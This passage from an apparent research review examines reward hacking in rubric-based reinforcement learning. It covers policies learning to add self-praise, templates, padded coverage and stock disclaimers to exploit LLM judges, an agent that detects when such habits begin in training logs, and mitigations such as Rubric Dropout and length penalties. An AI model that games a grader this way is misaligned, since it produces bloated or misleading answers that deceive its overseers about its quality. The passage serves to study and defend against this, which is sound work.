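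Suppose one in ten successful answers contains self-praise (odds of 1 to 9), compared with one in six unsuccessful answers (odds of 1 to 5). The odds ratio is 1/9 ÷ 1/5, or about 0.56. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers, and a ratio above 1 means the opposite.

On the general instructions, the ratio was 0.53 for self-praise, 0.86 for the three-part format and 1.09 for the rewarded words. The rewarded words appeared first in the policy's responses, followed by the three-part format and then self-praise. On HealthBench, the ratio was 0.57 for self-praise, 0.91 for the words and 1.02 for the blessing phrases, and the habit with the highest ratio again appeared first.

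The proposed mechanism is consistent with GRPO, which can make a feature more common just because it appears in successful answers. Self-praise appeared more often in answers that the ordinary judge scored poorly, so the ordinary reward counteracted the bonus until the policy had produced enough self-praising answers that scored well overall.

Six runs are too few to establish this. If the order of the onsets were random, both datasets would match the prediction about once in 36 tries. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because self-praise came last in both datasets and may be slow to develop for some other reason. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, although the team attributes the absence of hacking in two settings to rarity.

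The team repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and says that the relationship held at every bonus size. The figures for those two settings do not support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the odds ratio was 0.79 for the rewarded words on HealthBench and 0.88 for the three-part format on general instructions. The words had the lower ratio, so they should have taken longer to appear, but their onset came at step 133 and the format's at step 316. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. The difference between the datasets may explain it, but the team repeated only one setting from each, so the relationship cannot be checked within a dataset.

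In the repeated runs, a larger bonus sped up discovery. On HealthBench, the onset for the words came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

How fast a feature spreads after its onset seems to depend more on how hard it is to produce. When the team asked Qwen3-4B to use each feature, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at self-praise and in every attempt at the rewarded words, but in only 66% of attempts at the three-part format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other features gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of their onset. Self-praise is easy to produce, so a developer may have little time to intervene once training starts to reinforce it.

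### Finding the onset in training logs

Ordinary training has no second judge to show when a feature begins to spread. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It can also sample answers from any step, count patterns, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful searches, it first compared widely spaced steps, then looked more closely at the period when a suspicious pattern became common.

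The best version, running on Qwen3.5-plus, dated five of the six onsets to within 16 steps of the reference. It dated the onset of self-praise to step 482 on the general instructions (reference 478) and step 454 on HealthBench (reference 460). Its largest error was 82 steps, for the three-part format, but that estimate still fell within the reference range.

The agent's errors totaled 120 steps across the six logs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same Qwen model and between 269 and 420 with different Claude models. A simpler monitor read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and raised no alert in three of the six logs. It assessed each step separately, and a single self-congratulatory ending can look harmless if you haven't seen how rare such endings were earlier in training.

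The agent was better at finding when a habit began than at identifying it. A version of the agent on another Qwen model placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but mislabelled the habit as a formatting template. It also mislabelled the "feel free" endings as self-praise. A developer relying on those labels could change the wrong part of the reward.

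All six logs in the evaluation contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Each log also had only one planted feature. A real judge may have several preferences, which would make it harder to tell when any one of them began to affect the answers.

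## Coverage checklists and stock disclaimers in medical and science answers

Exhaustive coverage can raise an answer's score even when the judge makes no mistakes, because most rubric criteria reward including something. Self-praise differs in that it raises the score only when the judge accepts a claim it should have checked. Models trained on rubrics that reward coverage in medicine and science can end up writing long answers with more facts, lists and advice to see a doctor. The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, whose experiments separate the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions.

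### What a generated rubric contains

The rubrics in these experiments came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria written by language models. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, drafted criteria from the question and a sample answer. A model then merged these drafts. Finally, a model studied two high-scoring answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. Medical rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria, although the project's own principles call for between 3 and 25.

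*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the medical rubrics, for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. A doctor could answer in one sentence that it occurs mostly between ages 1 and 4, with a peak between 2 and 3. The rubric has 16 criteria, which require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two uses each of two synonyms for the condition. One criterion requires the answer to stay on the age range, and another requires a brief, direct statement of it, but an answer can meet the second with a short opening sentence, however much text follows.

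RubricHub also has no negative weights, by design. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3-14B model with penalties for pitfalls, it scored 63.2 on HealthBench, against 66.2 without them. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Noisy penalties can harm training, but most HealthBench criteria also reward including particular content, so the score may not show much of what the penalties were meant to prevent. Their comparison leaves out answer length and the number of false claims.

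### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, graded the answers on the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched on 92.1% in both subjects.

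The team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then:

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

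| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rewards are better evidence of hacking than the rising rate. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, which random mistakes at a steady frequency would not cause. The rate, however, could rise without hacking. A weak judge accepts some criteria by accident, and these make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria as the policy runs out of real improvements. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then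 slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Some of the 15–21% under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. In a separate test of agreement with medical experts' verdicts, the three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect), about the same as GPT-OSS-120B at 80.2.

### How judges credited missing content

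Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the judge's mistake, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types.

One medical criterion shows how the three types differ. It requires an answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in three ways:

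- It accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution.
- It fills in something unstated (34.6%). The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers the reason.
- It accepts a loose match (29.4%). The answer says only that blood volume changes during pregnancy.

These three answers are invented, but the recorded errors are similar. In one case, a criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge accepted several relevant examples instead. In another, it credited a recommendation that lacked the required reason. The judge's instructions were to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so the first type of error broke an explicit rule.

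GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. All three favor breadth over precision, because an answer that mentions many subjects can earn credit for claims it doesn't fully make.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A stronger judge removes many of these errors but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained policy. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

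The panel also rated the answers on 7-point scales without seeing the rubric. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, which it had not used for training.

| Rating | Change on RubricHub prompts | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
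| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the RubricHub prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With the weak judge, medical answers grew even more, to 4.1 times their original length, and their overall quality fell further. A better judge helped, but the trained policy's answers were still not preferred. Its best result was in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

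The panel's instructions may have widened the gap. The models had no rubric for the specific question, but they had general definitions of a good answer, which included conciseness and relevance. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the shorter answer. The human experts in this project checked verdicts on single criteria, and no people compared whole answers, so it is unknown how many readers would share the panel's preference.

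The effect was weaker on HealthBench. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on about 68% of prompts, excluding ties. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on about 57%. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which have more absence criteria. Those criteria could explain the difference in rubric scores but not the shorter answers, because the policy never trained on those rubrics. The prompts probably account for some of the difference.

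### What the policy added

To find out what had changed in the answers, the team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group carried the rest. RubricHub's absence criteria are worded positively. For example, one requires that the answer contain no incorrect medical statements.

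| What the criterion checks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
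| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers rose the most, by 34.9 percentage points, likely because a sentence telling the reader to consult a healthcare provider can earn points on many questions, while a fact about blood plasma helps with only one. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a shortcut that works on a generic criterion such as "well-organized" gets reinforced on every prompt that shares the criterion. Topic mentions rose more than lists, and lists more than specific facts, which roughly matches how easy each is to produce.

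The panel's safety rating fell slightly despite the extra disclaimers. Shan and Shao describe such disclaimers as boilerplate that can earn credit without real reasoning about safety. That seems plausible, but neither they nor Mahmoud and colleagues report how many of the added disclaimers were stock phrases rather than specific warnings.

Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer. The team compared each prompt only with itself at different checkpoints, because difficult prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and more errors, which hides the pattern in pooled data. Within prompts, the share of presence criteria met had a correlation of 0.525 with answer length, while the correlation for absence criteria was almost zero. Answers that met more presence criteria also made more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims did not change, so the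 extra errors seem to come from saying more.

Another result suggests why the policy covered so much. When the team gave the untrained policy the criteria as instructions, it earned about 75% of the available medical reward by the panel's grading, compared with 25% when it was given only the question. Training with the weak judge never raised the question-only score above 38%. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded when it was given the criteria. It didn't have them during training, and including everything that might be on the list is a sensible strategy when few points depend on leaving things out.

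The evidence that this imbalance caused the long answers is still correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues propose next experiments, such as changing the weights of the different types or adding targeted negative criteria. Li and colleagues ran the closest existing test when they compared training with and without penalties, but they did not measure the habit. None of the bonuses Wang and colleagues planted rewarded coverage.

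Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's health answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training with human-written rubrics, and 364 after training with the paper's reusable criteria. The starting model may matter, because its answers were probably already longer than Qwen2.5's. *Health-SCORE* also warns that a short answer can still exploit a rubric.

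### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

If a policy learns stock content because the same criteria are rewarded at every step, changing the criteria should weaken the habit. Yang and colleagues tested this with Rubric Dropout, which removes a new random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly.

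The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to prompts outside the training data. The medical prompts came from the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer hit the length limit.

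The table gives Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600, when the decline was under way.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

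Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so its main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, also gave less false credit with dropout, as the share of criteria it accepted but Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. With 60% of the criteria removed, however, the medical score was slightly below the score without dropout.

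The smaller gains may be chance. With half the criteria removed, the 4B medical model averaged 26.2 in one run but 23.1 in a second, no better than the 23.2 it averaged without dropout. The 8B science gains are about twice as large as the gap between those two runs, but they come from single runs.

Criteria can also overlap. Several of those for nursemaid's elbow cover the same age ranges, so removing one may leave others that reward the same sentence. If four criteria were exact duplicates and each had a 50% chance of removal, all four would be removed only one time in sixteen. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six settings, but the 2.8-point advantage is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs and disappears against the stronger one.

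Rubric Dropout supports the idea that a fixed list of criteria encourages templates. It does not test the imbalance between criteria that check for the presence of something and criteria that check for its absence, because removing criteria at random leaves the average mix about the same. Sonnet also used rubrics to grade the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a reader without a rubric would prefer them. The team did not count disclaimers.

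### Criteria that reward the wrong answer

If a criterion is wrong, a better judge or a changing selection of criteria does not help much. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on 169 questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence.

One question requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't provide a figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, apparently treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. The judge applied the rubric correctly and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that claimed 0.0% to exploit the rubric, but only 36 to the honest answer.

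Each test in the benchmark has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly.
3. A smaller Claude model scores that answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against a list of claims that the evidence does and does not allow.

A rubric fails if an answer that breaks those limits scores at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics written by eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on the model. On the 45 hardest questions, rubrics made directly from the lists of allowed and forbidden claims never failed. But those lists also defined failure, so this result mainly shows that a rubric with the right prohibitions can work on these questions.

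Detailed criteria sometimes did worse than vague ones. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hardest questions, and the rubrics generated by seven of the eleven models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. But they chose the hardest questions because generated rubrics had already failed on them, so the comparison is unfair to those rubrics.

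The failure rates also depend heavily on which model does the final check. On the hardest questions, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model.

The benchmark trains no policy, and its attacker can read the rubric, which a policy in training normally cannot. In a small test without an attacker, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 questions. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and in all 13 cases the generated rubric gave its top score to an honest answer. Generated rubrics can therefore steer towards honesty when nobody is trying to exploit them. Training falls between these two conditions, because the policy has no access to the criteria but thousands of updates reinforce whatever satisfies them.

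Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about rubrics in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that reward hacking happens mainly when a reward doesn't distinguish excellent answers from great ones, and they report that rubrics written to make this distinction substantially reduce the hacking. A bias towards coverage could still remain. RubricHub's third stage is similarly meant to identify what separates exceptional answers from excellent ones, but the policy trained on its rubrics still produced answers that the panel found bloated.

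### When thorough coverage serves the reader

An answer can lose more points by omitting required content than by running long. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models that answers clinical questions from HealthBench Professional. This later benchmark deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. Answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required points. Those between 2,000 and 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Beyond 5,000 characters, the deduction outweighed the gain from added length.

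These scores can't show how much a reader needs, because they come from rubrics, and a longer answer has more opportunities to satisfy a rubric's criteria, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes. A length penalty offsets some of that advantage, but it is the same for a vital warning as for a useless sentence of equal length. It also has no effect on training unless developers include it in the reward. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained without explicit limits on length. Its answers to the same benchmark averaged about 4,400 characters, compared with 3,100 for GPT-5.6-sol.

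An added fact helps if it might change what the reader does, but a rubric that rewards every relevant fact treats all readers alike. A parent who asks about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow gains little from a numbered list of anatomical factors. A parent whose child has a fever may need every warning sign, even if the list is long and most of the signs don't apply. A clinician may want a full list of possible diagnoses that would only worry a patient.

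The same is true of disclaimers. They carry more weight in HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, than in RubricHub (18.6% against 8.4%), so the physicians evidently thought referrals matter. A stock sentence satisfies some HealthBench criteria as easily as it does RubricHub's. Others require more. For example, one about a skin condition of the legs requires reasons to seek care, including the risk of ulcers. An answer that meets it tells the reader what to watch for, unlike a general suggestion to consult a healthcare provider.

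## Length: from longer answers to answers written to a target

Answers that cover more points usually run longer, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run they nearly tripled in length. But models were already getting wordier under preference training before rubrics became common, so rubrics can't be the only cause. A policy may drift towards longer answers because extra length keeps raising its score, or it may settle on a particular length because a criterion, a penalty or a token limit makes that length score highest. There is much better evidence for the drift towards longer answers than for settling on a particular length.

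### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They started with fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and used three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). For each set, they ran RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO is derived from.

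Answers grew longer in all three settings, and rewards rose. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would show gains within the bands. These gains made up 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the original ones. In another run, a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model kept answer lengths closer to the originals, and the figure was 15%.

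The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |answer length ÷ target length − 1|

An answer at the target length earns 1, and one that is 50% too short or too long earns 0.5. As another comparison, the team took eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model.

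| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Trained on the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 257 tokens, 58% wins | 94 tokens, 63% wins |
| Trained on length alone | 118 tokens, 56% wins | 252 tokens, 59% wins | 98 tokens, 64% wins |
| Longest of eight answers | 141 tokens, 48% wins | 249 tokens, 57% wins | 117 tokens, 52% wins |

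The length formula did about as well as the reward model in every setting, which is a poor result for the reward models. This doesn't mean that the annotators simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answer but won fewer comparisons, so training on length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented padding such as repetition and left more descriptive writing as the way to add words. When they removed that penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

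The team traced most of the length bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length within a batch was 0.72. After the team rebalanced the preference data to remove the advantage of longer answers, it fell to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting the human choice also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned little from the ratings apart from length. On RLCD, rebalancing hardly changed the correlation, so the bias there had some other source.

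Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may also have been biased towards length. If so, the win rates overstate the quality of the longer answers, and any benchmark that relies on an LLM judge could have the same bias.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The score is the model's average chance of winning. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length easily moves this score. The baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

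Their correction estimates what the score would have been if both answers had been the same length. Nobody rewrites any answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every instruction, record the judge's preference and the difference in length between the two answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference from a model term, a length term and a term for the difficulty of the instruction.
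3. Set the length term to zero and leave the others alone.
4. Recalculate the predicted preference for each instruction and take the average.

The regression has this form:

chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. The length term is a fitted coefficient multiplied by tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences). Tanh flattens for large values, so the hundredth extra sentence changes the term less than the first does.

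Suppose a model has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 1 in the regression, and the instruction term is zero. If its answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model would probably lose to the baseline at equal length. Doubling the difference in length would raise the uncorrected figure only to 68%.

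After the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although an increase of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The biggest drops in rank were among open-source models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's bias.

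A regression on answer length can't distinguish padding from useful content. If the extra paragraphs contained facts the reader needed, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for those facts too. The correction is also incomplete. The same version of GPT-4 still scored 21.6% with the concise prompt and 33.8% with the detailed one. That gap may be partly leftover bias and partly useful content that the concise answers left out.

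### A rival cause in the training loss

Answers can grow longer during training even if the grader doesn't favor longer answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained directly from a base model, wrote increasingly long answers as training went on, and many researchers saw this as a sign that it was developing skills such as self-reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may have come from the way GRPO averages its loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

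GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but the original version then divides by the number of tokens in that answer. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long while the other is 400. Training discourages each token of the short answer with a weight of 1/100, but each token of the long one with a weight of only 1/400. For correct answers, the same division means that training reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly. Training this way should make a policy's correct answers shorter and its wrong answers longer.

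The team's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each version, and a program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both versions as the reward rose. With the original, they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with the original, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though the arithmetic makes that the likelier cause of the difference in length.

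Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used in 2023, so the loss may have influenced the lengths in that experiment. It can't explain the reward models' preference for long answers, which Singhal's team measured separately. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives a length bias for PPO, showing that with common settings, averaging the loss over tokens favors longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. But not every result obtained with the original loss depends on the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected loss to repeat a comparison between training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends.

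The effect of this bias is harder to predict in rubric training, where few answers are simply right or wrong. GRPO penalizes any answer that scores below its group's average. If the long answers in a group score best, dividing by length weakens the push towards each of their tokens, but it also strengthens the push away from each token of the short, low-scoring answers. Overall, answers could become longer or shorter.

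Changes to the reward have had clearer effects on length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, because terse answers were enough to earn the reward for a correct outcome. With the paper's own reward but no length penalty, answers kept getting longer until training became unstable. In *Health-SCORE*, training with human-written rubrics made answers much shorter, while a fixed set of general criteria shortened them by only 12%.

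Differences like these are hard to attribute to the loss alone. But Liu and colleagues used a program as the grader, so their experiment cannot show how much the loss contributes when an LLM judge applies a rubric. Training two policies on the same rubric, one with the division by length and one without, would test this.

### Penalties and targets

Developers who want shorter answers often add a length term to the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the general form:

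total reward = task reward + λ × length term

Here λ sets how much length matters. The shape of the length term determines whether there is a particular length to aim for, and recent projects have used several shapes:

- The reward falls with distance from a target. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) states a number of tokens in the prompt, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000, and deducts points for every token by which the model misses it. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for being close to a chosen length.
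- Answers within an allowance cost nothing. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) leaves a turn alone up to 2,000 tokens, then applies a penalty that grows to about 0.1 near 5,000 tokens and gets harsher after that. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) allows a range around the length of a reference reply and penalizes answers on either side, with a heavier weight for short ones.
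- The penalty depends on the other answers to the same prompt, so there is no fixed number to aim for.

If the judge scores longer answers higher, penalizing length only above 2,000 tokens could produce many answers just under that limit, even to questions that needed 200. A target stated in the prompt is less likely to leave a fixed habit, because the target varies and the policy learns to follow it.

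There is little evidence that policies settle on a target length, and it consists mostly of average lengths. The clearest case is Singhal and colleagues' experiment with a reward based only on length. With targets of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, the trained policies averaged 118, 252 and 98. Without the penalty for straying from the starting model, they averaged 167, 248 and 163. The policies clearly moved towards their targets, although the RLCD policy trained without the penalty overshot by about a third. An average can also hide a wide spread, since a policy that alternates between 50 and 250 tokens averages 150.

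In early trials of the summarization project, summaries ran to as much as five times the target length. Counting tokens kept them much closer to the target than counting sentences did, perhaps because a policy can stay within a sentence limit by writing very long sentences. In the audio project, adding the length penalty kept answer lengths within a narrow range throughout training, but this doesn't show that the policy had learned to aim for a particular length.

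Token limits are easy to misread in the same way. In Yang and colleagues' science runs without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit. Those answers would probably have continued if the limit had been higher, which suggests that answers were drifting longer until the limit cut them off. A better test for a target would be to train several copies of a model with different penalty thresholds and plot the full distribution of answer lengths for each. If the lengths clustered just below each threshold, the penalty would be the likely cause.

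Length penalties can also interfere with learning. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length term from their reward models' scores, the reward failed to improve during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated annotators preferred them to the unpenalized policy's answers only 44% of the time. Sometimes training makes responses too short. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems began writing much shorter responses when its reward came from a classifier with access to a rubric. Adding a length term that takes effect only below 200 made its validation results steadier and raised its best accuracy by 4.7%.

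### Length-adjusted scores and requested word counts

Benchmarks can create similar incentives for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) introduced length-adjusted scores for HealthBench. To set the adjustment, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the scores against answer length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters lowers the adjusted score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

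Adjusting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's averaged 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

The deduction also varies between versions of the test. HealthBench Hard deducts 3.92 points for 500 extra characters, while HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on, deducts only 0.20. This may be partly because the models already scored around 95 on HealthBench Consensus, so longer answers could add little to their scores.

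Later models' answers on HealthBench average roughly 2,000 characters. GPT-5.4 averaged 2,275 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives averages between 1,764 and 2,285 for the three GPT-5.6 models. The length adjustment doesn't specifically favor 2,000-character answers, because shorter ones gain points. Adding material raises the adjusted score only while each extra 500 characters earns more than 2.99 points before the adjustment, and the length at which this stops depends on the question.

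There are other reasons to doubt that these models had learned a target. GPT-5.4's answers were already close to 2,000 characters before OpenAI introduced the adjusted scores. On HealthBench Professional, which also makes no adjustment at 2,000 characters, the GPT-5.6 models averaged between 3,228 and 3,618. A fixed habit of writing 2,000 characters should have appeared there too, although the clinicians' questions may need longer answers and the deduction is only half as large. The models aren't told about the penalty in their prompts, so any adaptation to it would have to come from training or from OpenAI's choice between versions of a model.

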